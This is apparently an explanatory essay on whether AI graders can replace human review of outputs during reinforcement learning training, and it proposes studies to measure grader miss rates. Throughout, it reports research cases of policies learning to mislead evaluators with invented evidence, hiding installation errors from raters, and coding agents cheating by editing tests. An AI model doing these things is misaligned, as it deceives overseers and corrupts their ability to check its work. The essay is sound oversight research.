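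Before training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers often contained flaws that showed the answer was wrong. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. Its programs became more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so readers relied on tests instead of following the logic. One program passed every test its reader wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find.

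When Wen and colleagues trained a policy on true correctness instead, it became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. They conclude that the policies learned to exploit human weaknesses because the graders were flawed. They also warn that a developer who reads a few outputs to check on training could be fooled in the same way.

### A grader that never saw the story

In 2025, researchers who had planned to build on this experiment reran part of it and concluded that faults in the set-up had probably produced much of the effect. In the reading task, the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that most of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The policies in the rerun chose the same letter for about 98% of questions. During training, the reward models received the question,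 the two answers and the policy's argument but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. In the programming task, the code cut short about 30% of the problem descriptions, although the researchers doubted that this explained most of the effect there.

The critics then repeated the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. The reward model's score and the policy's accuracy now rose together. When they removed the story and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the score rose, so the missing story can't be the whole explanation. The critics tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations.

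The original researchers replied that common training software shortens long texts and that many companies can't afford to train on them in full. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They still held that the deception was unintended, but accepted that others might define "unintended" differently. The critics pointed out that the paper had mentioned neither choice.

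The critique makes the experiment a poor guide to how often ordinary training has this effect, but it matters less for whether a human viewer would have caught the wrong answers. The readers had the passage, which the grader lacked, and they still approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers after training. However, they had only three minutes, about a fifth of the time it takes to read 5,000 tokens. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, so people could answer these questions if they had long enough.

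### Raters who see only part of what happened

A grader trained on people's ratings can inherit their blind spots even if it makes no errors in predicting them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze raters who see only part of an episode. ChatGPT users, for example, rate answers without seeing the web pages the model read to write them. Lang and colleagues assume that a rater guesses what might have happened and averages over her guesses:

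estimated value = sum over possible events of (probability she gives the event) × (true value of the event)

Her choices between episodes then follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these estimates in place of the true values.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can install normally and let any error appear in the log, add a command that hides errors, or skip the installation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6 and the rater thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt.

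| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Rater's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | Success message | 6 | 6 |
| Failure with the error visible | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Failure with the error hidden | Nothing | −6 | −3 |
| No attempt | Nothing | 0 | −3 |

If half of all installations succeed, an assistant that leaves errors visible has an average true value of 0.5, and one that hides them averages 0. The rater estimates 0.5 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors. Training would stop teaching this only if she thought an empty log meant a hidden failure more than five-sixths of the time. She already reads every log in this example, so more human viewing of the same kind would not help.

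Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns the rater's estimates exactly, and training then favors the policy whose episodes look best to her. If that policy isn't truly the best one, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy gets a higher score by making raters overestimate it more than they would the best policy. In overjustification, it gives up real value so that raters underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends his whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Similarly, an assistant whose rater is too suspicious of empty logs will fill them with details she doesn't want.

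A developer who knows what raters believe could correct for their mistaken beliefs. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, apply this to the robot hand. If the developer knows that the rater thought the hand was holding the ball, her approval shows that she values grasping, and the developer can reward actual grasping. In four small simulated cases, Lang and colleagues found that standard training never reached the best policy, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account reached it in three, one of them by luck. They knew their simulated rater's beliefs exactly, which no developer does with real people. Even when her beliefs are known, a rater's choices don't always reveal what she wants. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so her ratings can't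 show how much she minds the hiding.

### How well AI judges match people

Evidence that people can be fooled doesn't show that a grader would have done better. Researchers usually compare the two by having people and an AI judge mark the same outputs. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior in chatbots, six annotators checked 90 responses. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, about as consistently as they agreed with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues' reference panel likewise matched experts about as well as human graders match each other.

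An AI judge can agree with one person about as well as two people agree with each other, yet often choose differently when two people agree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) compared how people and an AI judge classified chatbots' replies to users who disagreed with them. The four categories described what happened to the chatbot's original claim. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people. But when two people chose the same category, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the researchers asked only whether the chatbot had kept or dropped its claim.

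AI judges do well when the fault is blatant. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents hard programming problems in a folder that also held the tests, so an agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or changing the tests. GPT-5 then read each final program and judged whether it cheated. On problems with clear requirements, it missed no cheating that the researchers knew of and wrongly flagged only one program, a legitimate one with an adjustable setting.

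However, the data contained only 12 cases of cheating in 308 submissions, and people read closely only the 27 submissions that some detection method had flagged. The count therefore leaves out any cheat that every method and the judge missed. GPT-5 also made two false accusations and missed two cheats on nine ambiguous problems, where a correct program could fail the tests. Gabor and colleagues consider nearly all of these four errors arguable.

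Agreement between AI judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than their agreement with people. In *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) had seven AI agents build predictive models from tables of data, each containing a shortcut that raised the score on public test data but failed on hidden data. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether each of 1,258 runs had used the shortcut, and they agreed on 93.6% of them. People then labeled 31 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. The researchers had deliberately chosen mostly difficult runs for this check. After they set aside unclear cases, each judge matched the human label on 19 of the remaining 25 runs. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of the 25, but on five of those the person disagreed with both.

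This sample is small and made up of hard cases, so it can't be used to estimate the judges' overall accuracy. But a developer who used one of these judges to check the other would have found nothing wrong with those five runs.

A judge can also match people closely on the examples a developer used to adjust it and do much worse on others. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 code directories, it gave exactly the same score as senior engineers 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, it did so 51.9% of the time. If it still matched the engineers on 80% of the original 15, it matched them on only about 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

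Engineers had scored only those 15 directories. A model tuned to imitate them had scored the rest, so some of the mismatches may be that model's mistakes. An exact match is also a strict test, and the judge was off by only 0.57 points on average. The tuning figure still greatly overstated how well the judge would do on new code.

Over four rounds, Wahi revised the judge's instructions by tightening the score definitions, capping the score for known defects and having the judge verify its reasoning, but the match rate never rose above its initial 46.3%. Having the judge write its reasons before its score, with the same rubric, raised the rate to 51.9%.

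### Noticing a fault without objecting to it

Some of the judge's errors were in how it weighed what it saw. One program in Wahi's set contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and described discarding errors as defensive programming. In a contract review, an AI agent flagged an illegal 36-month term that renewed automatically. A judge marked the agent wrong for not flagging a stray semicolon, and a human expert who read the verdict thought the judge had its priorities backwards.

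In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) tested this more systematically. An agent had to reconcile a set of customer orders, and its score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. If it had finished two of four required orders, it could raise its score from 50% to 67% by adding two unrelated orders to the list and completing them. Kezendirane wrote scripted episodes with this trick and showed them to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had done well at detecting two tricks that its prompt described.

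In an initial test, Gemini described the extra orders accurately in 16 of 20 judgments but flagged none of the episodes. It still flagged none of 25 new episodes when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. A weaker model flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that had not happened, such as the agent removing required orders. The study had no human readers, so we don't know how many people would have objected. A person who knew what the score was for would probably have seen the problem, but someone skimming a log of completed orders might not have.

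### Faults that reviewers missed

Graders also find errors that people overlook. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques of code. These critics caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' comments to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of that data was not code and the critics had trained only on code.

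A reward model trained on those ratings would have learned to reward the errors. A critic can do better because it also draws on what it learned in pretraining. But the critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a person into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

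Other comparisons also attribute some of the disagreement to human labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that language models detected labeling errors more accurately and consistently than crowd workers, who had minimal qualifications and no special training. For *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a person who couldn't see the original labels rechecked items that GPT-6 or another judge, JEV, had apparently got wrong. On one benchmark, the two judges disagreed on 69 of these items, and the person sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. On two other benchmarks, GPT-6's lead over JEV was larger by the person's judgments than by the original labels.

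### Four cases

A fault in an output can fall into one of four cases, depending on whether a person and a grader would catch it.

| | Grader catches it | Grader misses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Person catches it** | Programs that contained copied test answers, which GPT-5 and human reviewers both identified | Software that leaked memory until it crashed, which a judge rated 4 out of 5 and an expert rated 1 |
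| **Person misses it** | Errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless" and AI critics found | A robot hand that only appeared to hold an object, which raters approved and the reward model learned to reward |

The dispute about amortized oversight concerns the top right cell, which holds defects that people notice and graders miss. Conspicuous defects are in the top row by definition. Defenders of graders hold that graders miss few of these and that training won't add many more to that cell. The bottom left cell counts in favor of graders because it holds defects that they catch and people miss. Both miss the defects in the bottom right cell, so human viewing adds nothing there unless the viewers get more time or more information.

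*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives an idea of how small the top right cell can be before any training. An AI judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers, and people rated the same responses. People rejected 28.0% of the responses, and the judge accepted about one in 31 of those, or 0.9% of all responses. The judge also rejected 10.8% of all responses that people had accepted, often because they were correct but vague. The 0.9% matters more in training, where a model can learn to produce more of the responses the judge overrates.

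What a policy learns in training depends on how the grader's mistakes compare with people's. Lyu and colleagues' policy learned to write empty mathematics answers, which any reader would have rejected. Wen and colleagues' programming grader imitated readers closely, and its policy learned to write programs that fooled both the grader and the readers. As a reward model gets better at predicting raters, the raters will probably share a larger proportion of its remaining mistakes, so showing them the outputs will catch fewer of those mistakes.

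Whether people catch a fault can also depend on who is reading and how much time they have. Someone with three minutes misses a wrong answer about a long passage, but someone with an hour would probably catch it. GPT-4o's flattery pleased many users, while others complained.

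## What evidence would settle the question?

People could settle much of the dispute about graders by reading a sample of outputs from each stage of a training run.

If graders can substitute for human viewers, readers who had no part in building the grader will find an obvious defect in only a small share of high-scoring episodes, and that share will stay flat throughout training. These readers will object mainly to outputs that the grader also scored badly. If graders can't substitute for viewers, the share will rise as training continues, and it will be highest among the top scores, where the grader's overestimates are concentrated.

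The result could also be mixed, with the share rising under a cheap judge and staying flat under a strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues saw roughly this when a panel of AI models stood in for readers. The answer would then depend on how much a developer is willing to pay. If the share was high from the start and never moved, that would mean the grader was already poor, not that training had undermined it. Both sides should therefore write down beforehand what they would count as low and how large a rise would matter.

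### Reading outputs from every stage of a run

The main study would go like this:

1. The developer saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals during a large reinforcement learning run, along with the training episodes from around that point.
2. Each checkpoint also answers one fixed set of prompts, so that a change in the mix of training tasks can't look like a change in the policy.
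3. Researchers sort each checkpoint's outputs into bands by the training grader's score and draw a random sample from every band, with extra outputs from the top.
4. Readers see outputs from all the checkpoints in random order, with the prompts but without the scores. They answer one open question: "Is anything wrong or odd here?"
5. Two people read each output separately. An objection counts if both of them name the same fault.

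Readers should be asked an open question, because a list of possible faults would tell them what to look for. Even an open question makes people more suspicious than usual, so the sample should include answers that careful people wrote. If readers object to 2% of those, they find fault with good work roughly 2% of the time. Some readers should get packets of 30 outputs from one checkpoint, since nobody would spot a habit like the goblins in a single answer.

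The researchers then compute the grader's miss rate, the share of the outputs readers object to that the grader passes:

miss rate = P(grader passes | reader objects)

Scores rise throughout training, so a fixed pass mark would soon pass nearly every output. Setting the mark by rank makes more sense, for example by passing the top 80% of outputs at each checkpoint. Setting the mark at the lower edge of each band gives a miss rate for that band. With the mark at the top tenth, the miss rate is the share of all objectionable outputs that the grader ranked in the top tenth of outputs.

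The numbers in this example are invented. Each checkpoint produces 10,000 outputs, of which the grader passes 8,000.

| Band | Outputs | Readers object, early in training | Readers object, late in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top tenth | 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Other passing outputs | 7,000 | 490 | 300 |
| Failing outputs | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Early in training, the grader and human readers agree on 9,000 of 10,000 outputs, passing 7,500 and failing 1,500, so the agreement rate is 90%. Late in training it is still 90%, and the grader still passes 25% of the outputs that readers find defective (500 of 2,000). But among the tenth of outputs that the grader scores highest, the share with a defect rises from 1% to 20%, and the share of all defective outputs that land in that tenth rises from 0.5% to 10%. The policy has stopped making some ordinary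 mistakes that the grader used to pass and has learned new ones that the grader scores highly. This change is for the worse because training reinforces the top outputs most, but a developer who tracked only the agreement rate would see no change.

The study would take a manageable amount of reading. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3% in the top band requires about 770 outputs from that band at each checkpoint. With two readers per output, four minutes per reading and five checkpoints, the top band would take about 510 hours. That is about half the time needed to write the small batches of critiques in the estimate based on Ye and Benton's story experiment. Without sorting outputs into bands, readers would have to read 7,700 random outputs per checkpoint to see as many from the top tenth.

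### Planted defects

Random samples contain few rare defects, so researchers can add some. They take good outputs, insert a fault in half of them, and give the whole set to both the readers and the grader. A medical answer might tell the patient to swallow the whole packet, or a letter of condolence might name the wrong person. Since the researchers know where the faults are, they can count how many the readers and the grader each miss. Inserting the same faults into outputs from late checkpoints would show whether changes in the policy's style make the grader miss more of them.

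This test covers only faults that somebody thought of. An inserted sentence may also be easier to notice than a fault that a policy has learned to blend into its answers.

Researchers can also plant a fault in the starting policy, as Lyu and colleagues did with empty mathematics answers, to see whether training spreads it. Two of their precautions would be useful in any such study. They trained one policy against a judge built to accept every answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. The policy began to exploit this at step 150, after about 300 accepted answers, which showed that the set-up could detect exploitation. They also had two people label 150 of the policies' answers without seeing the verdicts of the program that looked for planted patterns, and the program had classified all 150 correctly.

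### Matched runs with and without readers

The last premise in the case for graders, that a low score can replace a person's reaction, needs a different test. Two training runs start from the same model, with the same prompts, grader and settings. In one, nobody reads any outputs until training ends. In the other, people read a random 1% of episodes during training and can stop the run, change the rubric or discard recent training. Afterward, new readers compare outputs from the two finished models without knowing which is which.

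Training is partly random, so one pair of runs is weak evidence. If reading made no difference, the run with readers would do better about half the time. The chance that all the pairs favor the same kind of run would then be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ for n pairs, which is 6% for five pairs and 3% for six. Six pairs require 12 training runs, and nobody will train a leading model that many times for this, so the experiment would have to use smaller models.

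The readers' run might also do better only because people spent longer improving its rubric. To help separate that effect from the effect of seeing outputs, a third run could have the same people revise the rubric at the same points in training without ever seeing an output.

### Predictions recorded before training

If developers can predict which mistakes a policy will exploit, they can fix them before the run, and having people watch matters less. Lyu and colleagues show how to test this. Before each of ten follow-up runs, they recorded a prediction of which planted pattern the policy would exploit first and the range of steps in which exploitation would begin. They based the choice of pattern on exposure, the undeserved rewards a pattern would earn per step at the start. Measuring how often the starting policy wrote each pattern took 4,000 answers, about 5% of what one run produces.

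Nine of the ten predictions were right, and in all nine, exploitation began within the recorded range. In four of the runs, a rule blocked one pattern. Three of the predictions for those runs were right, while predictions based only on how often the judge accepted each pattern were wrong for all four.

The one failure is instructive. The judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems, but it was already accepting 26% of the policy's answers, so the pattern earned hardly more than an ordinary attempt. The policy exploited a different pattern, which the judge accepted on 61%. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that takes this into account:

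expected advantage = p × (a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Here p is how often the policy writes the pattern, a is how often the judge accepts it, and q is how often the judge accepts the starting policy's answers. If both patterns were equally common, the second pattern's expected advantage would be nearly nine times the first's (0.35 against 0.04, before dividing both by the same number).

For a real training run, the developer would list every grader mistake that its staff and automated searches could find, estimate the exposure of each, and leave the list with an outsider until training ended. Readers would then look through the outputs. The defenders' case would be stronger if the readers found no common defects missing from the list, and much weaker if they found some.

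### Replacing human raters

Two statistical tools could reduce the amount of reading, and both have trouble when outputs change. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2025 paper, offers a procedure for deciding whether an AI judge can take over from human raters. Several people and the judge rate the same items. Researchers then set one person aside and see whether that person or the judge agrees better with the others. Let ρ_h be the share of items on which the person does at least as well as the judge, and ρ_f the share on which the judge does at least as well as the person. The judge wins against this person if the data show, with statistical significance, that

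ρ_h − ρ_f < ε

where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The researchers repeat this for each person, and if the judge wins against at least half of them, they conclude that it can replace human raters.

In an invented example, three readers and a grader assess 100 outputs, with ε set at 0.15. One reader, Ann, agrees with the other two better than the grader does on 16 outputs, the grader does better on 10, and they tie on 74. Ann therefore does at least as well as the grader on 90 outputs (ρ_h = 0.90), and the grader does at least as well as Ann on 84 (ρ_f = 0.84), a gap of 0.06. If the true gap were 0.15, a gap of 0.06 or less would occur only about 4% of the time, so the grader wins against Ann, although it did slightly worse than she did.

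The test needs several people to rate the same items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement by comparing the level of agreement in an all-human panel to the level when the AI takes a place on the panel. About 100 items are often enough. The paper warns that a pass means little if the people hardly agree with each other, and that the test can't detect errors the AI shares with them. It recommends separate tests for different groups of raters, which would matter for a habit like flattery that pleases users and annoys others.

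A pass early in training doesn't cover outputs the policy had not yet learned to write. Repeating the test later on 100 random outputs may not help, because in the invented table above only about two of them would be top-tenth outputs with a defect. Testing the top band alone would be better, but the cost allowance, ε, can hide a serious problem there. Suppose the grader passes everything in the band. Ann does better than the grader on 18% of outputs, where she and the others object to a real defect, and worse on 6%, where she objects to something nobody else minds. The gap is 0.12, so with 1,000 outputs and ε at 0.15, the grader wins even though it missed every defect in the band.

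### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not ask whether AI labels are good enough. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) describes it as combining predictions for unlabeled cases with a correction from a labeled sample, which gives valid results even when the predictions are biased. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula, which in words is

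estimate = average AI verdict on all outputs + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) on the outputs people read

The AI here should be a reference judge, since the training grader passes everything in the top band by definition. In another invented example, the reference judge checks 20,000 top-band outputs and flags 4.6% of them. People read a random 500 of these outputs and object to 9.0%, while the judge flagged 4.0% of the same 500. Adding that difference to the judge's overall rate gives an estimate that people would object to 4.6 + (9.0 − 4.0) = 9.6% of the outputs. If the people and the judge disagreed on 29 of the 500, this estimate is as precise as one from about 720 human readings alone.

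A bad reference judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the judge flagged nothing, the estimate would be the readers' own 9.0%. Skipping the correction is much riskier. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), when the judge was substantially biased, 90% confidence intervals based on uncorrected AI verdicts never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 90% of the time.

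Correcting an AI judge's scores with human labels works only if the judge's errors are distributed the same way in the outputs people read as in the rest. This condition fails if a developer later reuses human labels collected early in training, even if the judge catches 40% of defects throughout and never raises a false alarm.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs with a defect | 9% | 30% |
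| Reference judge flags | 3.6% | 12% |
| Correction from early human labels | +5.4 | +5.4 |
| Estimate | 9% | 17.4% |

The developer would see only a little more than half of the late defects. Dividing the 12% by the judge's 40% detection rate would give the right answer here, but training may push the policy toward defects that the reference judge also misses, which would lower that rate below 40%. It is safer to have people read a new random sample from every score band at every checkpoint.

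### What published studies leave out

Most experiments that follow a policy through training use AI models as the reference. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues compared the training judge every 20 steps with a stronger one that cost 20 times as much per token. They argue that a constant bias in the stronger judge could raise or lower all its scores but could not make them fall while the training judge's scores rose. That is a good argument against a fixed bias, but they concede that it doesn't rule out a judge whose errors change as the policy changes, such as one that becomes harsher than people would be on long, template-like answers. Human readers could settle whether the stronger judge's errors changed in this way.

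The policies are small by current standards; even Mahmoud and colleagues' largest had only 32 billion parameters. It is unclear how larger policies would change the results. In *Rubric Dropout*, the share of medical criteria that, late in training, the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected was 58% for the smallest policy, 47% for the middle one and 40% for the largest. Defenders of graders could take this as a sign that the problem shrinks with scale, but larger policies may also find mistakes in the graders that small ones can't.

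The runs are also short, at 300 to 600 steps. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research says its joint work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. A short run could miss this change.

The experiments that did use people asked them narrower questions. OpenAI's summarization labelers compared whole summaries, readers in Wen and colleagues' study of misleading answers judged whether an output was correct, and the CHERRL readers knew which feature to look for. Anthropic reported the share of training environments it had flagged, and the *MiMo-V2.6* developers reported the share of attempts that their grader confirmed as hacks. Neither figure measures how many outputs a grader passed but a reader rejected.

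### Can outsiders read the episodes?

Outside researchers could run the main study if a developer let them read training episodes. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), also from Apollo Research, notes that until recently outsiders often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. It argues that such tests could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development.

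*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, had started work with "employee-like" access. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), says that the six researchers have company laptops and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. This access would probably include training episodes. A month earlier, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) said that evaluators inside a company can watch models develop during training, but that no standards yet exist for what they should be able to see.

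Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove certain categories of information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table of miss rates might be easier to publish than details of how a company trains its models, because it would give competitors less to copy.

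OpenAI's arrangements are clearer. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, 2026, names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the terms for METR. It will be able to sample checkpoints and training episodes from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will look for misaligned behavior that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR could use the same access to read episodes by score band, but its stated purpose is narrower than asking readers whether anything is wrong or odd. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

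In a six-week pilot starting in early December, the nonprofit research lab Transluce plans to assess how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. This comes close to measuring a miss rate, but for the company's tests, not its training graders. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff may review a large number of transcripts from earlier training runs and request more, subject to OpenAI's approval. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may rule out findings about a model still in training.
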